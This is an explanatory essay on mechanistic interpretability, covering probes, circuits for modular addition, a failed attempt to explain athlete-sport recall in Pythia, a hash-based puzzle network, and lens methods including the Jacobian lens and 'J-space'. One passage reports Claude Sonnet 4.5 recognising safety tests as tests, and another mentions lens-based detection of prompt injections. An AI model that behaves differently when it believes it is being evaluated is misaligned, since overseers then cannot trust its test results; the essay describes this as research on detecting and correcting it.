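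Probes for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) also work best before the final layers. *DRIFT* (2026) reports a peak around layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3-4B. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) finds that intermediate layers predict recorded human brain activity better than the final layers do, and attributes this to the building of abstract features.

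This evidence doesn't contradict the arguments for difficulty, because reading a state is different from deriving its meaning. Reading a state means finding, from examples or labels, that it goes with something people recognise, while deriving its meaning means working out what it represents from the tokens and weights. The neuron for numbers of people is easy to read, but nobody has derived its meaning. Conversely, the shapes like electron orbitals in InceptionV1 came straight from the weights, but nobody knows how to read them.

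Probes and steering are ways of reading a model, and they work in the middle because people supply the meaning. To train a hallucination probe, someone has to collect true and false answers and label them. The probe then finds a direction that separates the two, but it doesn't show what else the layer contains or how the model computed that direction. High accuracy in the middle therefore helps people who know what to look for, but it is much less useful for a complete account of the network, which would also have to cover the features that nobody thought to label.

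### Will the middle yield?

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2022 about whether a complete account is a sensible goal. That year, the research company Conjecture summarised discussions among several laboratories and found a range of views on how messy networks are inside. Most expected large transformers to fall somewhere between clean circuits and a tangle of correlations. Some hoped for "enumerative safety", which would mean listing every feature in a model and checking that none is dangerous.

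By 2025 Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had given up on this kind of completeness. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him that year, wrote that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead". In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that matter directly for safety, and that it was measuring progress on tasks researchers can test today.

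Nanda's main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, but it often recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it from the model's internal state. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, so they could measure its behaviour properly. In Nanda's view, none of this relied on a near-complete understanding of the model.

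It shows what partial understanding can do, but the case was favourable because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Nanda reports that, in his team's work on sparse autoencoders, simple probes and steering were better at detecting or changing a known concept, while the autoencoders were useful for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of.

Supporters of the older goal think people have given up too early. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* argues that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that match their networks more rigorously. It adds that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to decide between explanations that are hard to tell apart. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. It argues that they should therefore be easier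 to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand.

A commenter on *an ambitious vision for interpretability* replies that the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of this detail, and no person can hold all of it. This seems right if "full understanding" means having the whole network in one's head. Even the one-layer attention-only models had tables too large for that. The objection is weaker if the aim is to be able to answer any particular question about the network, given enough time. The comparison with biology also fits this more limited aim, since biologists have learned a great deal about cells without a complete account of any one of them.

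For large models as they are now built, the evidence supports Nanda's view. Overlapping features and nonlinear layers have so far prevented exact derivation through the middle, while probes and steering already work there. But partial understanding can't support every intended use. Detecting a known concept takes only one good direction, whereas showing that a model contains no deceptive mechanism requires knowing that nothing important has been missed. An account of 95% of the middle doesn't show what the other 5% does. Nanda accepts this limitation. He describes interpretability as one safeguard among several and says that it won't solve safety alone.

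## Four networks whose ends were clear

An ordinary language model does so many things at once that it is hard to tell which obstacle stops people from explaining its middle layers. Networks with one narrow job are easier to compare. In the cases below, researchers knew or could quickly work out what the inputs and outputs meant. They explained the middle of three networks: one that adds numbers, one built by hand as a puzzle, and one that applies made-up functions. Researchers also tried to explain the part of a language model that looks up which sport an athlete plays, but did not succeed.

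### Addition as rotation

Addition modulo 113 works like the hours on a clock. After 112 the count returns to 0, so 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this. Its input is three tokens, such as "100 20 =", and its output is 113 logits, one for each possible answer. Between them, the model has a residual stream 128 numbers wide, 4 attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons.

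There are 113² = 12,769 possible questions, and the model trained on 30% of them. It soon memorised those but kept failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the rest right too. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Nanda and his colleagues needed to know what the model had learned before they could explain it.

They found that it treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The model then adds as follows:

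1. The embedding turns a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles, for a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b). This relies on the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a similar one for the sine.
3. The output weights rotate the result back by each candidate answer c and add up the frequencies:

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

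The α_k are positive weights. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest logit. The network needs no extra step to wrap around at 113, because a full turn leads back to the start.

One frequency would be enough in principle to pick out the right answer, but only by a tiny margin. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. With the model's five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is off by 8 scores 1.4.

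On the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda said that the first step is easy, though people expect it to be the hard one. The embedding is a lookup table, so the model only has to memorise 113 values of each wave. The hard part is the multiplication in the second step.

### Finding the frequencies

The 128 values in W_E's column for the number 57 mean nothing on their own. But the columns are labelled in order from 0 to 112, so the researchers could track how the embedding changes as the number increases and use a Fourier transform to split that change into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a substantial size. The arbitrary axes of the residual stream didn't affect this result, because rotating the stream leaves the total size of each wave unchanged.

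They did the same at the output end. The product W_U W_out, which connects each neuron to the 113 labelled answers, contained five of the same six frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A cosine and a sine at each of these frequencies reproduced the whole matrix with an error below 0.55%.

If the account drawn from the two ends is right, the ten combinations of middle neurons that the output weights use should carry the cosines and sines of w_k(a + b). A single wave of that form explained 93–98% of the variation in each combination. For frequency 14, the cosine combination was about 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), close to the equal coefficients that the identity requires. Of the 512 neurons, 433 largely followed a single frequency.

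Nanda and colleagues then removed parts of the computation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits made the model much worse, while deleting everything else reduced its error by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the error to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. The 70% improvement supports the account, but it also means the formula adds slightly better than the network it describes. Nanda attributes the difference to leftover noise from memorisation. He also concedes that it was "kind of weird" to run the model on every input and then delete frequencies from the collected results.

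Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could track the five frequencies during training. They found that the rotation method had been forming since about pass 1,400, though this was not visible in the model's answers. Accuracy on new questions jumped only after pass 9,400, once training had started to clear away the memorised answers.

### The right basis, and a gap in the account

Waves suit addition because adding 5 moves every number the same distance around the circle. Multiplying by 5 doesn't, and earlier studies of modular multiplication had reported that models need every frequency for it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained almost the same transformer to multiply modulo 113 and at first saw the same thing, with none of the 512 neurons following just one frequency.

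Nguyen then analyzed the same network with the numbers listed in a different order. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 17 modulo 113. With the numbers sorted by exponent, 496 of the 512 neurons followed a single frequency, and the embedding had four strong frequencies. The result held for about 80% of random seeds. A researcher who knew only the first analysis could easily have concluded that the middle of this network had no clear structure.

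Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) point out in *A Toy Model of Universality* that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition, and they extend the approach to other groups, including permutations.

There is also theory about why training settles on waves. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that the statistics of the addition data amount to shifting the numbers around the circle, and a Fourier transform separates such shifts into independent waves. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a neuron trained alone need not settle on one frequency. In wide networks, even neurons that do settle on one frequency are individually noisy. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that the neurons for each frequency have evenly spread phases, so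 their errors cancel in something like a majority vote.

The original account also had a gap in its hardest step. It described what enters the MLP layer and what leaves it, but not how ReLU neurons, which cannot multiply, produce products of waves. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for a related model with fixed attention, which simply averages the points for a and b. The average of two points on a circle lies at half the summed angle, s = w(a + b)/2, so the neurons have to double it. Each neuron reads s with its own phase φ and writes to the logits with phase 2φ. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral:

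∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full turn, and each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve. Yip and colleagues used this to bound the layer's error without running every input, and the pattern held in 150 other transformers. So people can explain a nonlinear layer, and may understand it better as a whole than neuron by neuron. But finding the integral took several groups nearly two years, on one of the simplest tasks in the field.

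### Locating a fact in a language model

Nanda later led an attempt to do the same for part of a real language model. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They published the work as *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

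Google DeepMind's team located the lookup by patching activations from the output backwards. This led them to head 20 in layer 16, which reads from the last token of the athlete's name. They multiplied the head's OV matrix by the unembedding rows for the three sports, which gave them a three-way classifier made entirely from the model's weights. The classifier could replace everything from layer 16 onwards at the name's position and still get 98% of the athletes right. When they applied it to earlier layers, it was already about 90% accurate by layer 6.

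The team also simplified the input. The first two layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. When the name has only two tokens, the sum of two vectors can replace this process, with one vector looked up for the first name and one for the surname. Attention from layer 2 onwards hardly mattered. This left five MLP layers, 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons, which mapped names to sports with 86% accuracy.

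The researchers had therefore isolated a short section from the middle of the model and given it two clear ends. According to the argument from distance, this section should have been much easier to explain than the whole model.

### Two hypotheses about the lookup

The layers have to respond to the combination of first and last names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that doesn't mean someone named Michael Duncan did. A purely linear layer can't respond to the combination, because its outputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" must have the same sum as its outputs for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan".

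A single ReLU neuron can, by computing ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), which is positive only when both names are present. Superposition would let the model share such neurons between athletes, with each neuron firing for many people and each person activating many neurons. In this first hypothesis, which Google DeepMind's team called single-step detokenization, every neuron reads the names and writes the facts directly. It made three predictions, and all of them failed:

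- The five layers should work in parallel. But cutting the connections between them did real damage, especially those leaving layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team tested nine facts about Michael Jordan and found almost no correlation between the neurons that mattered for each. The one moderate exception was a pair of years, for his draft and an Olympics.
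- The neurons that write the sport should combine the names themselves. But their own nonlinearity typically supplied only about 23% of the effect of combining the names, so earlier layers had already done much of the work.

The second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", was that the early layers scramble each pair of names into a code unrelated to the codes for other pairs, and the later layers look up that code. If so, nobody should be able to read the sport from the scrambling layers. But trained probes were already 50% accurate on the summed names, compared with 33% for guessing, and their accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Real athletes also produced larger outputs than made-up names even in the early layers, although pure scrambling should treat both alike.

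Some scrambling does happen. On a scale where 0 means that the outputs for the two parts of a name add up and 1 means that this additive structure is gone, most of the layers scored 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 when their weights were randomly shuffled. So a weaker version of the hypothesis may be right, but the researchers found it extremely hard to falsify, because almost any result fits the claim that the early layers mostly scramble and the later ones mostly look up.

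One neuron did make sense. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 fired more for baseball players than for others, and replacing its activation with its average raised the model's error on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. Outside the task, it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on the "goal" in "goalkeeping".

The team located the lookup by experimenting only on large pieces of the model, such as whole layers and heads. Explaining how the lookup works would have meant describing thousands of neurons, each of which contributes a little to the lookup for many athletes and depends on neurons in earlier layers. The team gave up on explaining it after six or seven months of full-time work.

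### Do memorised facts have readable steps?

Google DeepMind's team then asked whether there had been anything to find. They distinguished "microfeatures", which single out one example, such as "is Michael Jordan", from "macrofeatures", which many examples share, such as "first name is George". In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature available beforehand helps with the answer, because if one did, people could use it to guess new cases. Computing general properties on the way to the answer therefore wouldn't help a network do such a task.

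Its neurons can still be described. One neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and so on through the list. The team argues that lookup tables like this are the only descriptions available. Modular addition is different because the model has to answer questions it has never seen, so it needs something general, such as an angle.

The argument is convincing about what training rewards, but it doesn't prove that memorised facts must be unreadable. A network could use one neuron per athlete, which would be wasteful but perfectly readable. Recalling an athlete's sport also isn't pure memorisation. Some surnames point to one famous athlete, and a name's cultural origin may hint at a sport, which is presumably why the summed names alone gave 50%. The team calls such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb" and expects the rules, though not the exceptions, to leave readable traces.

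Later work has looked for memorised content in the weights. *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares directions in weight space by how much a small step along each one changes the model's average error. Adjusting weights that hold one memorised passage affects few examples, so the average barely changes, whereas adjusting weights used for shared computations affects many. Goodfire uses this difference to edit a model so that it recites less. This supports the idea that memory and general computation differ inside a network and helps locate the memorised part, but it doesn't explain how the lookup works.

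### A puzzle built from 2,500 layers

The trading firm Jane Street published a network with all its weights and challenged people to work out what it did. The network took a short text, such as "vegetable dog", and output 0 for almost every input. It had about 2,500 linear layers with ReLUs between them. A university student named Alex solved the challenge.

He began at the output, as the puzzle suggested. All the weights were whole numbers, so a person had clearly designed the network. The second-to-last layer held three copies of a 16-byte value v, offset by one from each other, and the last layer combined them with weights 1, −2 and 1. For each byte, this computes

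ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

where x is a fixed number set by the biases. If v = x, the result is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v is one too high, it is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and every other whole number also gives 0. The last layer adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is 1 only if all 16 bytes match. Alex now knew the exact value that the rest of the network had to produce.

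Working backwards from there was much harder. He spent hours tracing dependencies between neurons without finding a part he could recognise, then tried to hand the whole network to a solver as a system of equations. He cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 by merging neurons that only copied a value and neurons that computed the same thing. He also worked out the range of values each neuron could take. A second kind of solver reduced what was left to 20,000 variables and then made no further progress.

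Alex then considered what the designer might have built. If search couldn't solve the puzzle, the network probably computed something hard to reverse, such as a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length code. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, which also suggested a hash. Alex ran some text through the network and compared the second-to-last layer's values with several common hashes of the same text. The values matched the MD5 hash, which is 16 bytes long.

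Once he knew the algorithm was MD5, he could interpret the middle of the network. He noticed that the network produced the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. To find out why, he ran an ordinary MD5 program, recorded its internal variables at each step, and searched each block of the network for neurons with the same values. These matches let him trace the error to the first seven layers, which stored the length of these texts wrongly. The designers hadn't intended this bug. The bug also shows that his first comparison, which used particular texts, had not established what the network does in general.

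Alex still didn't know which input gives 1, because understanding MD5 doesn't make it reversible. The example text was two lowercase words, so he guessed that the answer was too and tried pairs of words until one had the right hash. An earlier attempt had failed because his list of 10,000 words was too short.

### A small transformer that follows new rules

A person built the puzzle network from a known algorithm, which makes it an unusually friendly case. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a trained transformer whose method nobody knew beforehand. It has two layers that read a prompt and two that write the answer, with eight heads of each type of attention in every layer. Each prompt defines some symbols and a made-up function, then asks for the function's output on new symbols. For example:

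- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink
- A S B = ?

The function S outputs the colour of its last symbol, then the first, then the last again, so the answer is "blue red blue". The model answered 94% of 2,000 new prompts correctly.

The researchers worked backwards from the unembedding. One head contributed most to the logits by attending to the next colour and copying it. They then traced its queries and keys to find what determined where it attended. The first "pink" in the definition belongs to D, the third symbol in "B S D", so the query in effect encodes position three. In the question, position three holds B, and earlier heads attach this position to the colour blue. The query and key therefore match, and the head copies "blue".

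To test this, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information for A and B inside the model. The head's attention moved from one colour to the other, as predicted, while random shuffles had no such systematic effect. The model's accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, because two other heads do a similar job and still partly worked. Removing any single head did little harm. The circuit therefore explains one way the model can produce the answer, but not everything that contributes to it. The analysis also leaves out the MLP layers.

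The account does explain how the model handles functions it has never seen. The model only has to represent which position each output colour comes from, not what S means. Accordingly, probes failed to identify the function from the model's internal states. The model's method is also narrow, since accuracy fell to chance when the researchers wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B". They found a similar circuit in a second model with more layers and longer outputs.

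### What made the difference

All of these networks had clear inputs and outputs, so that can't explain the outcome. Size and depth don't explain it either, since the puzzle network had about 2 million nodes across thousands of layers, and the sports lookup network had 50,000 neurons across five layers.

In the networks that people could explain, someone could name a quantity that ought to appear partway through, calculate it without the network, and then look for it:

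| Network | Quantity expected in the middle | Where it turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | cosine and sine of w_k(a + b) | ten directions across the neurons |
| Puzzle | internal variables of MD5 | groups of neurons in each of 32 blocks |
| Made-up functions | position of each symbol | queries and keys of the main output head |
| Sports lookup | nothing known between name and sport | not applicable |

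A quantity like this turns an open-ended search into a test that can fail. It can also supply the basis, meaning the set of directions to examine. The directions for cos(w_k(a + b)) don't line up with single neurons, so nobody would have found them by inspecting neurons one at a time. The ends narrowed the candidates, most directly in modular addition, where the same five frequencies appeared in the weights at both ends. In the puzzle, the last layer gave only the 16 target bytes, and the idea of a hash came from outside the network.

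Pythia's lookup was surely harder to read because its neurons also handle every other kind of text, as the baseball neuron's response to "External Links" suggests, while each of the successful networks did only one job. But memorisation itself also seems to be a large part of the problem. The Google DeepMind team trained small networks only to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, and found them no easier to interpret.

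The sample is also biased, because researchers chose modular addition and the made-up functions partly for their clean structure, and Jane Street wanted a puzzle that someone could solve. Much of what a language model does is less regular than addition but more regular than a list of athletes. When a model continues a news report or a conversation, no textbook gives the intermediate quantities, so researchers have to guess them, as they did with the position signal in the IOI circuit.

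## Reading intermediate states as words

In the sports lookup, nobody could name a quantity to look for between the athlete and the sport. One way to find candidates without guessing is to turn the model's intermediate states into words. The unembedding already does this at the output, where it turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. Methods called lenses extend this to earlier layers. A lens is a fixed map from the state at some layer to scores over the vocabulary, so it gives a ranked list of tokens for every layer and position.

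### The logit lens

The simplest lens applies the model's unembedding directly to an intermediate state. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) tried this on GPT-2 and called it the logit lens. One test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor") at earlier layers and "oregressive" (as in "autoregressive") at later ones. At the very first layers, it sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes a word of the right part of speech. By the middle of the model, the final prediction was usually already ranked near the top.

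The logit lens can work even though the stream's coordinates are arbitrary, because all the layers share them. The final state is the state at layer ℓ plus whatever the later layers add, and the lens leaves those additions out. In effect, it adds up the direct logit attributions of everything up to layer ℓ. As nostalgebraist points out, a network could rotate its state at every layer and still make the same predictions, but the lens would then fail. This is unlikely in transformers because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and because training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

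The lens can still miss information that the model has. In one test text, the first sentence was about people who say "plasma" and mean a state of matter, and the second began "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly continued with "plasma", but the lens ranked the word first only in the last few layers. For the model to copy the word, its earlier layers must have kept some record of it in a form that the unembedding didn't pick up.

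The logit lens hardly works on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

They also found that the logit lens is biased. Averaged over a large amount of text, it gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion weights differ by only 0.0068 bits. Part of the reason for the bias is that the later layers' additions don't average out to zero, so leaving them out shifts every prediction in the same direction. The way the model encodes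 information also changes from layer to layer, and a few coordinates with very large values can distort the result.

### Two ways to correct for the layer

Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction called the tuned lens. For each layer, they train a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ to translate the state into the form the unembedding normally receives, so that the lens's prediction is as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Training a full set of translators takes under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. The resulting predictions are much more accurate and less biased than the logit lens's.

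The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes its correction from cause and effect instead. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by asking how a tiny change to the state at layer ℓ and position t would change the final state at position t or any later position t′. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They average these matrices over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts:

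J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The three lenses then differ only in what they do to the state h before the unembedding. Here "norm" is the model's final normalization:

| Lens | Scores over the vocabulary | Source of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | W_U norm(h) | none |
| Tuned lens | W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ) | training to match the final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | W_U norm(J_ℓ h) | average effect of h on present and later output |

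Averaging over texts separates a concept from how a model uses it in one text. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the logit of "8" by 3 in a question about a spider's legs, but by 0 in two other texts. The same push raises the logit of "spider" by 2 in the leg question and by 1 and 3 in the other texts. "8" gains more than "spider" in the leg question, but on average "8" gains 1 and "spider" gains 2, so the J-lens labels the direction "spider".

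For a comparison of all three lenses, take a stream with two dimensions and ignore the normalization. The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "8" and (−1, 0) for the meaningless fragment "vah". Halfway through the question about legs, the state is h = (−2, 1). Let J_ℓ have the rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1), and let A_ℓ have the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 1), with b_ℓ = 0:

| Lens | Corrected state | "spider" | "8" | "vah" |
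|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (−2, 1) | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tuned lens | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Jacobian lens | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | −3 |

The logit lens returns a fragment because the layer encodes "spider" differently from the output. The tuned lens returns the answer because its training rewards this. The J-lens returns the intermediate step, "spider". The numbers are invented, but Gurnee and colleagues report the same pattern in Claude models.

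### A lens that skips to the answer

One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts has "red" as its answer and "Mars" as an unstated step. They number layers by percentage of depth, so layer 50 is halfway through the model. On this prompt, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. They attribute this to the tuned lens picking up early signs of what kind of token is coming and then returning the most likely token of that kind.

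The tuned lens is even less informative in the first third of the model, where the matrix A_ℓ barely changes the state and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. Someone who used a tuned lens to show that early layers "guess" common tokens might therefore be describing b_ℓ rather than the model.

The tuned lens depends on directions that matter to the model. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affect the lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then erased each one inside the model. The sizes of the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. But a lens can use the right directions and still label them with the answer instead of the step that leads to it. That is acceptable for following how a prediction develops. Belrose and colleagues used the changes in the prediction from layer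 to layer to detect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a model's input. The detector was perfect or nearly so on five of nine tasks, though a simple distance measure on one middle layer did better or about as well on eight of the nine.

Gurnee and colleagues compared how well the lenses find intermediate steps, using six groups of prompts for which they knew the step in advance. In every group, the J-lens ranked the step higher than the other two lenses did. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and large for tasks such as arithmetic with several operations. On the two-step questions, deleting the J-lens's direction for the step also changed the output about twice as much as deleting either other lens's direction. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which its inventors count in its favour.

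The comparison slightly favors the J-lens, since its inventors chose the prompts and used only steps with a single-token name. Even so, the choice of prompts alone doesn't easily explain the difference in causal effect. Gurnee and colleagues also say the logit lens recovers much of the same content and remains very useful in practice.

### The J-space

Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. There are more tokens than dimensions, so one can write any state as a weighted sum of enough J-lens vectors, in many different ways. They therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. A state's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and the rest of the state is the remainder.

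The three arrows at 120° from the discussion of superposition show why the limit k matters. If k is 1, the J-space consists of three rays. A state of length 2 that lies 30° from the nearest arrow has a component of length 1.73 along that arrow and a remainder of length 1, so a quarter of its squared length is outside the J-space. If k is 2, the J-space covers the whole plane, because every point lies between two of the arrows. Gurnee and colleagues usually set k to 25 or less. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, after about 25 J-lens vectors, adding another typically improved the fit no more than adding a random direction would.

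The J-space component's share of the variance in the model's activations differed between layers but never exceeded 10%. In roughly the first third of the model, the words read from it are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they name abstract concepts that often persist over several tokens, and after that they become predictions of the next token. The last two stages resemble the concept and output phases that Wendler and colleagues found in Llama-2 with the logit lens.

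A separate experiment suggests that the change around layer 38 is real. The researchers followed sentence openings such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. This result can't be an artefact of the J-lens, because the measurement doesn't use it. It doesn't show that the early layers lack content that words could name, and Gurnee and colleagues leave that question open.

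Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space by comparing it with global workspace theory from neuroscience. In this theory, information becomes consciously accessible when the brain places it in a small shared store that many processes can read. The comparison is about function, and they take no position on whether models experience anything. Some of the evidence for a shared store comes from the weights. The next MLP layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. But the theory also describes separate specialist processors and feedback loops. They found no evidence of such processors, and a transformer has no such loops within a single pass.

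### Report, deliberate thought and unspoken steps

The first experiments concern what a model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" component of the state with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

This is partly expected, because the J-lens finds directions that make a model say particular words. A better test starts with concept vectors found without the lens. The researchers recorded the model's state after prompts like "Tell me about rugby", subtracted the average over other concepts, and split the result into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component held only 6–7% of the variance. They then repeated the swaps with each part separately, after scaling both to the same size. Swapping the J-space component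 put the new item among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

Other experiments tested whether instructions can change what is in the J-space. The model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange", along with words such as "imagine" and "focused". When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". None of these words appeared in the copied text.

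Part of this effect comes from mentioning the concept at all. Naming it in the prompt without any instruction put it in the J-space almost as often as asking the model to focus on it, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference. Calling it irrelevant to the task reduced its presence to well below the level for a bare mention. In another test, the model read the same passage after different questions. The word "past" appeared in the J-space when the question was about when the events took place, but not when the task was to predict the next word, even though the model needed the tense for both. So the task affects what enters the J-space, but the citrus example alone is weak evidence of deliberate control.

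The experiments on intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out matter most for reverse engineering. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" component with "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 two-step questions, each with a randomly chosen replacement for the intermediate step, the answer that fit the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

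Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" vector already contained some "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The steps also appeared in order on "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", where 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then 49.

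Gurnee and colleagues again tested whether the J-space was special by finding each step's direction without the J-lens, this time on 90 questions. Swapping the direction's J-space component changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance. The remainder's effect might come from later layers recovering the concept and writing it back into the J-space. Holding the relevant J-space values fixed to prevent this reduced the figure to 6%.

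If many parts of the model read the same J-space content, one swap should change several kinds of answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes replacing "France" with "China", which changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency to "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". Swaps were less successful on average. Of 192 swaps covering countries, months, animals and number words, 76 produced the intended answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, which could mean that the model stores small numbers in some other form.

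### What the remainder does

At least nine tenths of the variance lies outside the J-space, so it matters what the rest of the state does. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted in the middle.

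In a similar experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines all had about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have kept track of the number of characters, yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the model was asked for the length of a line, it answered "46", and numbers did appear. Replacing the forties with sixties in the J-space changed the answer to "65" but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

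The researchers also deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, across a range of layers. This barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text. Performance on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero under the heaviest version, and Sonnet 4.5 became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translation, summaries and sonnets. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, probably because the written steps replaced the ones it would otherwise have held internally.

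A J-lens readout lists only part of what a state contains. The lens starts from the output vocabulary, so it favours content that has a name there and that tends to make the model use that name. A running character count can guide line breaks without meeting either condition. The same is true of the position signal in the IOI circuit, which no token names.

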